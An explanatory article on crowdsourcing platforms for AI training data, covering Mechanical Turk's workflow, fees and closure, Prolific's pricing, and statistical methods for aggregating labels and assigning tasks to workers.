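# Crowdsourcing platforms for AI training data: how they allocate labelling work and set rewards

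## How does a labelling job run on a crowdsourcing platform?

A crowdsourcing platform for AI training data is an online marketplace where developers of machine-learning systems (software that learns patterns from examples) buy those examples from large numbers of people. The requester, a company or a researcher, posts the work and pays for it. The worker does the work, usually as an independent contractor. The platform connects the two, handles the money and charges a fee. Much of the work consists of microtasks, small repetitive jobs such as naming the animal in one photograph. Workers are usually paid a piece rate for these, a set sum per finished task however long it takes. The best-known marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026.

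Requesters buy three main kinds of work. In labelling, the data already exist and workers add a description to them. Krista Pawloski's first job on Mechanical Turk, in 2008, was to tag photographs with as many keywords as she could, so a photograph of a cloud also got the tags "sky" and "daylight". In the second kind, workers produce new data, such as text or speech. Pawloski once spent a day saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times, as she recalls in her October 2026 essay for In These Times, *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*. In the third kind, workers judge AI output, for instance by reading two chatbot replies and picking the better one.

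The kind of work limits how a requester can pay for it. An expert can supply the correct label for a photograph of a poodle, and anyone can hear whether a recording contains the requested words. But when workers are asked which of two chatbot replies they prefer, there may be no right answer, in which case a rule that pays for correct answers can't be applied.

### From photographs to labels

Suppose a requester has 10,000 photographs of dogs and wants a model that recognises breeds. *Using Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth for Crowdsourcing* (2025), a walkthrough of Amazon's labelling tool, describes a similar case in which the model needs labelled examples to tell a Chihuahua from a Bulldog, and labelling thousands of images by hand takes too long unless many people share the work. In the summer of 2026, the requester could still have taken the job to Mechanical Turk.

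The requester first splits the job into tasks, one for each photograph. Mechanical Turk called these Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. The requester then prepares instructions. Ground Truth supplied web page templates that show the worker both the task and its instructions, according to *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Besides explaining the breeds, which is easy, the instructions have to cover what a worker should do with a crossbreed, a blurred picture or two dogs in one frame. Otherwise workers will handle these cases differently, and the requester will pay for labels that disagree largely because the instructions were incomplete.

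Next the requester decides who may take the tasks. Mechanical Turk called these conditions qualifications. A requester could set a test, or pay extra for workers with particular characteristics or for "Masters". Amazon picked Masters with statistical models that used workers' approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work. Workers could not apply for the status, and Amazon could take it away.

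AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* lists the remaining settings for jobs that went through Ground Truth: the price per task, how long a worker has to finish a task, how long a task stays available, and how many workers label each item. The requester also had to declare that the data contained no personally identifiable information, or the job would fail.

Microtask platforms have mostly used posted prices, where the requester fixes the price in advance and workers either accept the task or ignore it. The main alternative is a reverse auction, in which workers bid the price they want and the requester chooses among them, but labelling auctions are known mainly from research.

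A requester who asks for three labels per photograph is using redundancy, which means having several workers label the same item. The requester then combines the labels into a single answer, a step called aggregation. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which two votes for "poodle" beat one for "dachshund". Many requesters also mix in gold questions, tasks whose answers they already know, to check whether a worker is paying attention.

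### Approval and payment

In July 2026, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* described the same job from the worker's side. Workers saw a list of tasks they qualified for, and accepting one started a timer. If time ran out, the task became available to other workers. Workers could return a task they found too hard without harming their rating. Amazon also capped the number of tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to stop people from running automated scripts.

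After a worker submitted a task, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. If the requester did neither, the task counted as approved. The requester could reject an answer that it believed was wrong or that ignored the instructions, and the worker was paid nothing for a rejected task. Amazon did not judge these disputes. A worker who objected could write to the requester, but Amazon warned that some requesters did not read their messages every day. Under the *FAQs*, the requester owned all submitted answers, with no stated exception for rejected ones.

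When a requester rejected a task, the worker lost a few cents in pay and their approval rating fell. This rating was the share of their submitted tasks that requesters had approved. If a worker had 980 approvals out of 1,000 and one requester rejected a further batch of 100, the rating would fall from 98% to about 89%, and the worker could no longer take tasks from requesters who required a rating above 95%.

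Pawloski writes that requesters could deny that a worker had done a job and refuse to pay, without repercussions. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems she dealt with. Both women were organisers at Turkopticon, a worker-run group that began in 2008 as a website for rating requesters. Their accounts are good evidence that unfair rejection happened, but they don't reliably show how often, because people came to them when something had gone wrong.

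Approved rewards went into the worker's earnings balance. New workers had to wait at least ten days after their first submission before they could schedule a transfer every 3, 7, 14 or 30 days. The money went to a US bank account or, for many workers outside the United States, only to an Amazon gift card. A requester could add a bonus to the stated reward. On Mechanical Turk, bonuses were entirely at the requester's discretion, but the requester could announce a rule for them beforehand. Experiments on performance-based payment, in which workers earn a bonus for work that reaches a stated standard, rely on such rules.

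### What 10,000 images cost

At three labels per image and 5 cents per label, workers receive 10,000 × 3 × $0.05 = $1,500. The platform's fee is extra. Mechanical Turk charged 20% of rewards and bonuses when it closed, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, so its fee for this job would be $300. Prolific, which is still open, charges more. In November 2026, Prolific's *What is your pricing?* listed its fee as 42.857% of rewards for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits.

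| Platform and customer | Fee on rewards | Fee for this job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, before July 2015 | 10% | $150 | $1,650 |
| Mechanical Turk, September 2026 | 20% | $300 | $1,800 |
| Prolific, academic or non-profit, November 2026 | 33.3% | $500 | $2,000 |
| Prolific, corporate, November 2026 | 42.857% | $643 | $2,143 |

Two of Mechanical Turk's fee rules could raise a requester's costs considerably. The first was a minimum fee of 1 cent per assignment, meaning one worker's completion of one task. The 20% fee on a 5-cent label was 1 cent, so the minimum applied to any label priced below that, and a requester who paid 2 cents a label owed a fee of 50%. The second was a surcharge of another 20% on tasks with ten or more assignments. Nine labels for each dog would have cost $5,400 with the fee, and ten would have cost $7,000. Workers would have received $500 of the extra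 $1,600.

Prolific requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. Requesters should not use bonuses to reach the minimum. At 5 cents a label, workers can therefore spend no more than 22.5 seconds on each photograph, or 15 seconds at the recommended rate. That is probably enough time to label a dog's breed, but for a task that takes a minute, the posted price would have to rise to just over 13 cents.

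Amazon doubled Mechanical Turk's fee in 2015, and Engadget's *Amazon makes it more expensive to get people to do stuff* (2015) reported the ten-person surcharge as part of the same change. Horton (2015), an economist who studies online labour markets, expected both requesters and workers to lose from the increase, with the split depending on how responsive each group was to price. His earlier work on optimal platform fees had concluded that most platforms set fees as if even a small increase would drive nearly everyone away. If that assumption was wrong, Amazon had room to charge more.

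### Mechanical Turk from 2005 to 2026

Amazon announced Mechanical Turk on 2 November 2005. People usually give tasks to computers, but AWS's *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005) described a service that let a program send a task to a person and get the result back as if from another piece of software. Its example was recognising objects in photographs, which children could do but the best computers of the time did badly. Amazon had first built the system to help label data on its own store, and named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human chess master hidden inside.

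In 2018 AWS began promoting the service as a source of labels for AI training through SageMaker, its machine-learning product. Amazon said in its documentation that the workforce had more than 500,000 people, but that count was not recent, and it has not disclosed how many were still active at the end.

In July 2026 Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would take no new customers from 30 July, but wrote in a notice on its website that "Existing users will not be impacted by this change." SiliconANGLE (2026) still expected the service to retire soon. On 25 August Amazon posted a banner announcing that the service would close permanently on 30 September. Kauffman reports that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner, and that most of the workers she met heard the news from one another. Amazon sent a bulk email two days after posting the banner.

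Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026) on the closure gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject finished work and pay bonuses, after which Amazon would approve any remaining work. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two other Amazon products, Ground Truth and Augmented AI (a tool for adding human review to automated systems). Ground Truth customers could previously choose Mechanical Turk workers, an outside labelling company or their own staff. Only the last two options remain, and Ground Truth has been closed to new customers since 30 July.

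Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure. It wrote on the front page of Amazon Mechanical Turk that it regularly evaluates its programs and had decided to close this one "following an assessment".

Pawloski told CNBC that Mechanical Turk had been in decline for years because Amazon put less into it and workers moved to new rivals, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). As another reason for the closure, TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points to AI systems that can now do many of the simple tasks. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) adds that workers' use of chatbots had undermined the platform as a source of human data, and that AI laboratories now tend to use specialised vendors.

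These explanations are all plausible and compatible with one another. But they come from outside the company, and it is hard to tell which mattered most without figures on active workers or posted tasks. Pawloski said that some insurance and travel companies still relied on the service and were looking for a replacement, so some demand remained.

### The platforms that remain

The closest substitute for Mechanical Turk is a self-service marketplace such as Prolific, where requesters still post their own tasks and set their own rewards. In November 2025 Prolific counted more than 200,000 active participants, including "AI taskers" and "domain experts". It leaves approval and rejection to the requester, much as Mechanical Turk did. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* also advertises a managed service, in which the company's staff recruit and train workers, check the work and deliver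 a finished dataset at a negotiated price. The labelling companies that AWS lists in its online marketplace for Ground Truth customers sell a similar service. A requester with confidential data can use its own employees or contractors. Expert platforms, many of which pay by the hour, have taken over much of the harder work.

Most experiments on crowd pay took place on Mechanical Turk. *Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, which draws on records of 3.8 million tasks from 2014 to 2017, notes that researchers in human-computer interaction, language processing and computer vision used the platform widely. Requesters there posted a fixed price per task and could refuse payment and damage a worker's rating. Workers therefore already had a reason to be careful, so an experiment that added a bonus measured only its effect beyond that of the threat of rejection. Where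 workers are paid by the hour, or where rejections are rare, the same bonus could have a larger effect or none.

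## How many people should label each item?

Labels from crowd workers are often wrong. Microsoft, describing one of its research projects, says the two main reasons are that workers may lack the expertise for a task or may have no incentive to do it well. A requester can't usually spot the wrong labels without redoing the work, so the common remedy is to have several people label each item, hoping the correct labels will outnumber the mistakes.

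Suppose three workers now label each of the 10,000 dog photographs only as "poodle" or "not a poodle", and each worker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right in both cases, so it is right 89.6% of the time. For any odd number of labels n and worker accuracy p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where k is the number of correct labels and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k workers are right.

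The costs below assume 5 cents a label and Mechanical Turk's final 20% fee.

| Labels per photograph | Total cost | Majority right, 80% workers | Majority right, 60% workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | $1,800 | 89.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | $3,000 | 94.2% | 68.3% |
| 9 | $5,400 | 98.0% | 73.3% |

With workers who are right 80% of the time, going from one label per photograph to three costs $1,200 and yields 960 more correct answers, or $1.25 for each. Another $1,200 yields only 461 more, at $2.60 each. It takes about 39 workers of 60% accuracy to match three of 80%, which raises the total paid to workers from 15 cents to $1.95 per photograph. Below 50% accuracy, voting makes the results worse. Three workers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

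A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best worker alone. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when three workers of different accuracy beat the best of them. If their accuracies are 90%, 70% and 50%, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the requester would do better to ask only the most accurate worker, provided they know who that is.

### When workers make the same mistake

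The accuracies in the table are optimistic because they are calculated as if workers' errors were independent. Suppose a fifth of the photographs show a poodle cross that most people take for a poodle. Workers are 95% accurate on the other photographs but only 20% accurate on these, so their average accuracy is still 80%. A majority of three is then right 81.5% of the time instead of 89.6%. A majority of five does slightly worse, at 81.1%, because the extra votes make the majority more likely to mislabel the crosses.

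Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove more generally in *Don't Label Twice* that, for a given average accuracy above one half, voting helps most when all items are equally hard. If workers always get some items right and always get the others wrong, voting does not improve accuracy. More votes from the same crowd won't correct the labels on the poodle crosses, though clearer instructions or an expert might. Workers who ask the same chatbot would share its errors in the same way.

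### The Dawid–Skene method

A simple majority gives every worker an equal vote. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to weight the votes without knowing any of the true answers. They developed it to classify patients whom several clinicians had assessed. The method estimates each worker's error rates from the current best guess at the answers, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps.

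Here five workers have answered "is this a poodle?" for six photographs.

| Photograph | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

1. Start by treating the majority answers as true.
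2. Score the workers against them. Ana and Ben each match on five photographs out of six (83%), and Cal, Dee and Eve on four (67%).
3. Turn the scores into odds and weigh the votes again. Ana and Ben are right five times for each error, and the others twice. For photograph 6, the case for "yes" is 5 × 5 = 25 and the case for "no" is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The probability of "yes" is 25/33, or 76%, so the two better workers overturn the majority. (Half the majority answers are "yes", so neither answer starts with an advantage.)
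4. Score the workers again, this time counting each answer by its probability of being right. Ana and Ben rise to 93%, while the other three fall to between 54% and 56%. Weighing the votes again puts "yes" for photograph 6 at about 99%.
5. Repeat until the numbers settle.

The example uses a single accuracy for each worker to keep the arithmetic short. The full method estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true class. If a worker calls every curly-haired dog a poodle, the matrix allows her "no" to count as much stronger evidence than her "yes".

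That 99% may be too high. Ana and Ben agree on every photograph, but the method would rate them just as highly if Ben were copying Ana. Hu, Liang and colleagues also found, in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, that popular methods of this type heavily overestimate the accuracy of the combined labels when the individual labels are poor.

In practice, Dawid–Skene often improves only modestly on majority voting. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) note in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that requesters rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, which gives the method little data. The benefit was small even on the photograph collection MS-COCO, with about nine crowd labels per image. A model trained on majority votes reached an F1 score of 0.433, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false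 alarms, compared with 0.447 using Dawid–Skene and 0.512 using the collection's final, cleaned labels.

### How much redundancy does a target error rate require?

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how many labels per item a requester must buy to reach a chosen error rate. Their answer depends on the crowd's quality, q, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all workers, where p is a worker's accuracy. A worker who guesses (p = 0.5) contributes 0, and a perfect worker contributes 1. If everyone is 80% accurate, q is 0.36, but if everyone is 60% accurate, it is only 0.04.

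If a share q of workers is always right and the rest guess, the required number of labels per item grows in proportion to (1/q) × log(1/ε), where ε is the target error rate. Even a requester who knew which workers were reliable would have to toss a coin when every worker on an item was a guesser. With ℓ labels, this happens with probability (1 − q)^ℓ, so the error rate can't fall below ½(1 − q)^ℓ. If 30% of workers are reliable, an error rate of 1% takes at least 11 labels per item, and 0.1% takes at least 18. Halving the share of reliable workers has a larger effect, raising the minimum for a 1% error rate from 11 labels to 25.

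Karger and colleagues' algorithm achieves this scaling without knowing which workers are reliable. Like Dawid–Skene, it gives more weight to workers whose other answers fit the emerging consensus. With majority voting, the cost scales with 1/q² in the worst case, so halving q can quadruple it.

The theorem is a better guide to how the required number of labels scales than to the number itself. To guarantee a 1% error rate with the crowd above, it requires about 565 labels per item, far more than the algorithm needed in simulations. Karger and colleagues also tested the algorithm on Mechanical Turk, where 28 workers each answered 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third. The crowd's q was about 0.175, and the algorithm began to beat majority voting at around eight labels per question. A requester who buys the usual three to five labels from a similar crowd might as well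 use majority voting.

### More labels or more items for training?

For $1,800, a requester can buy three labels for each of 10,000 photographs or one label for each of 30,000. If the labels are for training a model, the extra photographs may improve it more than cleaner labels would.

Sheng and colleagues tested this in 2008 on 12 datasets with known answers, flipping some labels at random to imitate careless workers. On a mushroom dataset, when labels were 60% accurate and the model had 100 examples, relabelling those examples improved the model more than adding new ones. When labels were 80% accurate and the model had 50 examples, adding new ones helped more. Relabelling is more useful when labels are very noisy and the model already has enough examples that each new one adds less.

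The right number of labels also depends on the price of the item. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and workers were 60% accurate, buying five labels for each example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Buying several labels therefore makes more sense for an expensive item, such as a medical scan, than for a photograph from the web, which is nearly free.

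Khetan and colleagues strengthened the case for single labels by using the model itself to judge the workers. Dawid–Skene fails with one label per item because there are no other workers' labels to compare it with. Their algorithm trains a model on the raw labels, compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions, then trains again with less weight on the labels of workers who often disagree with the model. This works if each worker has labelled enough items. For a simplified case with two classes, equally good workers and free unlabelled items, they derived that one label per item is best when workers are at least 82.5% accurate. In their experiments, single labels also gave the best results at much lower accuracies, including on MS-COCO with real crowd labels.

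Recent work mostly favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied models that predict how a panel of people would label emotions in conversations. Each further label on the same item improved the predictions less than the one before. On one dataset, the first extra vote cut log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 tests, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that search models learned to rank results better from one relevant passage for every query than from up to four passages for fewer queries. However, the extra labels in that study were different passages, not repeat votes on the same passage.

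Some evidence, however, favours collecting several labels per item. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compared active learning methods, in which the model picks the items to label next. Methods that used several labels for each chosen item tended to beat those that relied on the single best annotator. Active learning selects informative items, and a wrong label on one of these probably does more damage than on a random item.

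A requester can also buy one good label instead of several weak ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumed that good labels cost $1 and weak ones 10 cents, and fine-tuned language models on mixtures of the two. The best choice was only weak labels for budgets of $64 or less, a mixture for budgets between $256 and $1,024, and only good labels for larger budgets.

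### Why test sets need different treatment

A model can end up considerably more accurate than its training labels, because random label errors partly cancel out in training. Suppose a model is trained on 100 similar photographs of poodles, each with an 80% chance of a correct label. If it learns whichever label is more common in the group, its chance of learning the wrong one is less than one in a billion. Real models don't follow the majority this exactly and can memorise individual errors, and a mistake that most workers share doesn't cancel out.

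Errors in test labels distort a model's score. If 80% of the labels are right, a perfect model scores 80%, because its correct answers count as errors wherever the label is wrong. On a two-class task, a model that is really 90% accurate scores 74%, assuming its errors are independent of the labellers', so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. In general, if label accuracy on such a task is q (a different q from Karger's), a gap shrinks to 2q − 1 times its true size. This is a good reason to buy several labels per test item when the score itself matters, for example when a buyer requires 95% accuracy.

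Often, though, the requester only wants to know which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best for this, given a large enough budget. Going from one label to three raises label accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, which makes the measured gap between the models 32% larger. But the same budget covers a third as many photographs, so the random error in the gap grows by roughly 73%. In their numerical checks of nearly five billion combinations of settings, single labels were consistently best. The result can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse model, if combining labels favours the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive.

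Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated ratings based on five real datasets, and compared a model that answered just as the human raters did with a slightly corrupted copy. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to tell the two apart on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results for the same budget.

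Much of the conflict arises because the tests measure different things. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct answer and each model gives one fixed reply, as when a classifier detects poodles in images. The models in the rater studies give a spread of answers, and some of the measures compare that spread with the human one, which a single rating per item can't reveal. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, therefore recommend more items for scoring against the majority answer and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

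The best number of ratings per item can depend on the dataset, even when the measure is the same. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on real ratings, accounting for the fact that each person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. For accuracy against the majority answer, one rating per item worked best on a set of social media comments, but 40 worked best on a set of chatbot conversations. Ignoring raters' habits also made small test sets look more reliable than they were. The same people had rated the comments in batches of 20, and keeping those batches together in the simulation raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

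### Giving some items more votes

Paying for the same number of labels on every item wastes money on the easy ones. Jia Deng and colleagues varied the number by category when they built ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs introduced in 2009. They showed Mechanical Turk workers the definition of a category and candidate photographs from the web, and the workers marked the photographs that belonged. Most people can recognise a cat, but far fewer can recognise a Burmese cat, so two "yes" votes are weaker evidence for the breed. For each category, Deng and colleagues first had at least ten people vote on a small sample of photographs. They used these votes to estimate how likely a photograph was to belong to the category after each pattern of "yes" and "no" votes. They then collected votes on each remaining photograph only until that likelihood passed a set threshold, which took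 few votes for cats and more for Burmese cats.

A fixed budget covers more images if labelling stops once an image's label is certain enough. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated this with a budget of 15,000 labels, calculating certainty from each labeller's known accuracy, and got roughly 23% to 50% more labelled images.

Requesting more labels only when workers disagree works badly with inaccurate workers. If each worker is right 60% of the time, three workers will agree on the wrong answer for 6.4% of items, and those items will never be relabelled. Meanwhile, the requester keeps paying for labels on items that will always divide workers. Sheng and colleagues got better results by also considering whether a model trained on the data was unsure of the item. Across their 12 datasets, models reached an average accuracy of 79.5% this way, compared with 73.7% when every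 item received extra labels in turn.

Karger and colleagues proved that adapting to earlier answers can't improve how the cost scales in the worst case, if requesters can't identify good workers and use them again. But they assumed that all items are equally hard, and ImageNet's rule was useful because some items are harder than others. Their assumption that requesters can't identify and reuse good workers matters more for deciding which worker should get which task.

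### When people disagree for good reason

The discussion so far has treated a minority answer as a mistake, which is usually fair when people are labelling a dog's breed. But if six people out of ten find a comment offensive, the other four may have understood it and hold a different view. A majority vote records "offensive", just as it would if all ten had agreed, so a model trained on the result can't learn that people disagree about the comment.

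Weighting the votes can make this worse. Dawid–Skene scores workers by how well they fit the consensus, so if most of the crowd comes from one country, workers from elsewhere may look inaccurate because they find different things offensive. The method then gives their labels less weight on all the other items too.

The simplest alternative is to keep the individual votes and train on the proportions, so that the divided comment counts as 60% offensive. Sheng and colleagues tested a version of this in 2008, using a weighted copy of each example for each answer it received. When workers were 60% accurate, this matched or beat majority voting, and when they were 80% accurate, it made no difference. But all the disagreements were errors added artificially, so the test shows only that keeping the votes does little harm when there is a right answer.

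A requester can't tell from split votes alone whether people hold different views or some of them were careless. Knowing who gave each answer helps, as does having enough answers from each group to compare. Collecting that many answers quickly becomes expensive. *Who and What?* (2026) argues for many labels per item but acknowledges the expense. It suggests first using existing datasets to find the kinds of items on which groups of people differ, and then collecting the extra labels for those.

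## Who should be given which task?

A requester who can identify accurate workers needs fewer labels per item, and one who also knows what each worker is good at can do even better. Most platforms do little to match workers to tasks. They decide who may see a job, and the first eligible workers to take it do the work.

### How platforms share out the work

Prolific calls each job a study, and a study without filters is open to all participants, first come, first served, according to its *How are studies distributed*. Jobs fill quickly this way. Prolific's *Why am I not seeing studies or study places available?* warns that the last place can go before a worker has clicked "Take part". The requester gains only speed, since the first person to click on a dog-labelling job may know nothing about dogs.

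The rule also favours people who can watch the site during researchers' working hours, when most studies appear, according to Prolific's *Why am I not receiving any studies?*. Prolific spreads the work a little by temporarily sending fewer invitations to people who have recently done many studies, and by emailing only a random subset of eligible participants about each new study. Amazon Mechanical Turk did less to share work out. After each submission, it offered the worker another similar task, so someone who arrived early could complete much of a batch.

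A qualification test should raise quality, but it takes time and shrinks the pool. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that 787 candidates on Prolific tried a test to qualify for rating summaries. The test used 20 samples that experts had already rated, and 167 people passed. *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models notice early signs of danger in videos, had a much stricter entry rule for its Mechanical Turk workers. Across 50 videos, they had to match experts on more than 98% of category labels and more than 90% of timestamps and descriptions, and seven people passed. At 15 seconds per label, the 30,000 dog labels from the earlier example would take 167 people about 45 minutes each and seven people about 18 hours each.

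The labelling platform Toloka recommended a fuller procedure in its *General criteria*: a set of training tasks, then an exam, then a "retry pool" where people who had made mistakes could improve. Requesters could also store each worker's record of correct answers as a skill score and use it to filter workers. Toloka's *Toloker selection* (2023) described basing these scores on either gold questions or agreement with the majority. Toloka also calculated some scores itself across many projects, so new requesters didn't have to test everyone from scratch.

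Approval thresholds are quicker, because the requester only has to set a minimum rating, but they are cruder. A worker may have earned a 99% rating by transcribing receipts, which is weak evidence that she can identify dog breeds. Thresholds probably help partly because workers want to protect their ratings. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) notes that this incentive exists on Prolific even when the wage is fixed.

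Limits by country or language help when a task needs local knowledge, but they slow the job and exclude capable people elsewhere. Prolific applies these limits using workers' answers to profile questions. Toloka could also infer a worker's region from their internet address. An example in its documentation admits people from either of two regions whose Toloka skill score is at least 60. Requesters on Prolific can also ask for a sample that matches a country's population, and people from groups still missing from the sample then see more work.

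Under routing, software chooses the worker's next item. *Task Assignment*, part of the manual for the annotation tool Potato, describes several rules for this. One sends out the items with the fewest labels, so every item soon has some. Another sends out the items with the most disagreement, which puts more labels on hard cases. Potato measures disagreement as the number of different answers divided by the total number of answers, so an item split three to one scores the same as one split two to two. Neither rule uses information about the worker, so neither improves the match between people and tasks or changes who gets work.

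### Ann, Ben and the matching problem

Suppose Ann labels 95% of birds and 85% of road signs correctly, while Ben labels 80% of birds and 78% of signs correctly. If Ann takes a bird and Ben takes a sign, the requester can expect 0.95 + 0.78 = 1.73 correct labels. Swapping the tasks gives 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65. Ann is better at both, but her lead is 15 points on birds and only 7 on signs, so the requester should give her the bird. Over 10,000 such pairs, this yields 800 more correct labels for the same money.

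A separate test for each type of task, with a pass mark of 80%, would lead to the worse match. Ben would narrowly qualify for birds but not for signs. For both to work, Ann would have to take the signs, and the expected total would be 1.65.

Giving each person their best task doesn't always work either. Suppose Ben is instead 93% accurate on birds and 60% on signs, so both people are now best at birds. If Ann arrives first and takes the bird, Ben gets the sign and the total is 1.55. Giving Ann the sign and Ben the bird raises the total to 1.78.

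When a requester knows each worker's skills and who will turn up, standard optimisation methods find the best assignment. If workers also name their prices, as in an auction, the requester has to weigh skill against cost. On a real platform, the requester usually doesn't know in advance how skilled the workers are or which of them will turn up.

### Learning workers' skills during the job

Ho and Vaughan (2012), in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, proposed a method for assigning tasks to workers who arrive one at a time, often more than once, and must each get a task on arrival. The requester has several types of task and can assign each type only a fixed number of times.

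1. During a learning phase, say the first 10% of arrivals, give each worker the type of task she has done least often, and score the result.
2. Average her scores on each type to estimate her skills.
3. Set an internal price for each type of task. The price is higher when many good workers compete for few places. Nobody pays it.
4. For the remaining arrivals, subtract each type's price from the worker's estimated skill. Give her the type with the highest result that still has places.

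With the second set of skills above, a price of 0.2 on birds and 0 on signs produces the right match. Ann scores 0.75 for birds and 0.85 for signs, so she gets the sign task. Ben scores 0.73 for birds and 0.60 for signs, so he gets the bird task.

The prices are the values x that minimise γ Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ maxᵢ(ûᵢ − xᵢ). Here γ is the share of arrivals used for learning, bᵢ is the number of places for task type i, and ûᵢ is a worker's estimated skill at it. The second sum runs over the arrivals in the learning phase. If Ann and Ben are the only arrivals, with one place for each type and γ left out, the minimum is 0.2 + 0.85 + 0.73 = 1.78, which equals the best possible total.

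Ho and Vaughan proved that, with high probability, the requester gets at least (1 − γ)(1 − 2ε) of the value available to someone who knew every skill and arrival in advance. The term ε bounds the error in the skill estimates and is roughly proportional to √(nk/γm), where n is the number of task types, k the number of workers and m the number of arrivals. A longer learning phase therefore gives better estimates but leaves fewer tasks to use them on.

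The guarantee holds only if workers arrive in random order and each one appears often during the learning phase. If every arrival is a new person, no method can do better than guessing. Giving the wrong tasks to a few rarely seen workers can also greatly worsen the results if those workers are far better than the rest.

For a test on Mechanical Turk, Ho and Vaughan created the skills artificially. They showed workers sample ellipses that appeared to be sorted by length, colour or angle, so that different workers learned to look for different features. The 612 workers took the job 8,000 times in total, each time sorting ellipses in all eight types of task for 5 cents. Ho and Vaughan then replayed the records, giving each method only the result of the task it had assigned.

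When the tasks were a mix of easy, medium and hard, methods that always gave each worker their best available task led at first. Ho and Vaughan's method finished ahead because the others ran out of easy tasks and had to give hard ones to people who couldn't do them. Its advantage was small when the tasks differed only in the skill they needed. Its average gain over random assignment levelled off after about 2,000 to 3,000 worker arrivals.

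The theorem can't explain this success. A guarantee at 95% confidence would require each of the 612 workers to appear at least 87 times in the learning phase, which is impossible with only 800 arrivals. Of these workers, 268 did the job only once. The method evidently works under weaker conditions than the proof requires, though real skills probably differ less sharply than those in this experiment.

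A bigger difficulty for labelling is that the method assumes the requester can score each piece of work quickly and accurately. A requester who could do that for every photograph wouldn't need to buy labels, so the learning phase has to use gold questions. The requester needs about 240 checked answers each from Ann and Ben before the gap between her 85% accuracy on road signs and his 78% is twice its standard error. At 5 cents an answer, those 480 answers cost $24.

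Many workers leave long before then. *Multinomial Subset Routing with Sum-Max Rewards and Operational Constraints* (2026) tested a newer routing method on crowd labels from 2010. Of the 677 workers, 407 had given fewer than five labels that the researchers could check. Workers' skills can also change during the job. *From Novice to Expert* (2026) proposes estimating each worker's learning curve and detecting when it levels off, so that a slow start doesn't permanently count against them. So far, the evidence for this method comes from simulated workers.

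### Choosing items for whoever turns up

*Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) points out that when the requester doesn't know the true answer, the value of a new label isn't immediately clear. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2015) built a system, QASCA, that estimates this value before assigning work. Like the Dawid–Skene method, QASCA keeps a probability for each possible answer to every item. When a worker arrives, it estimates how her label would change those probabilities for each item she hasn't yet seen, then assigns her the items that would most improve the expected quality of the final results.

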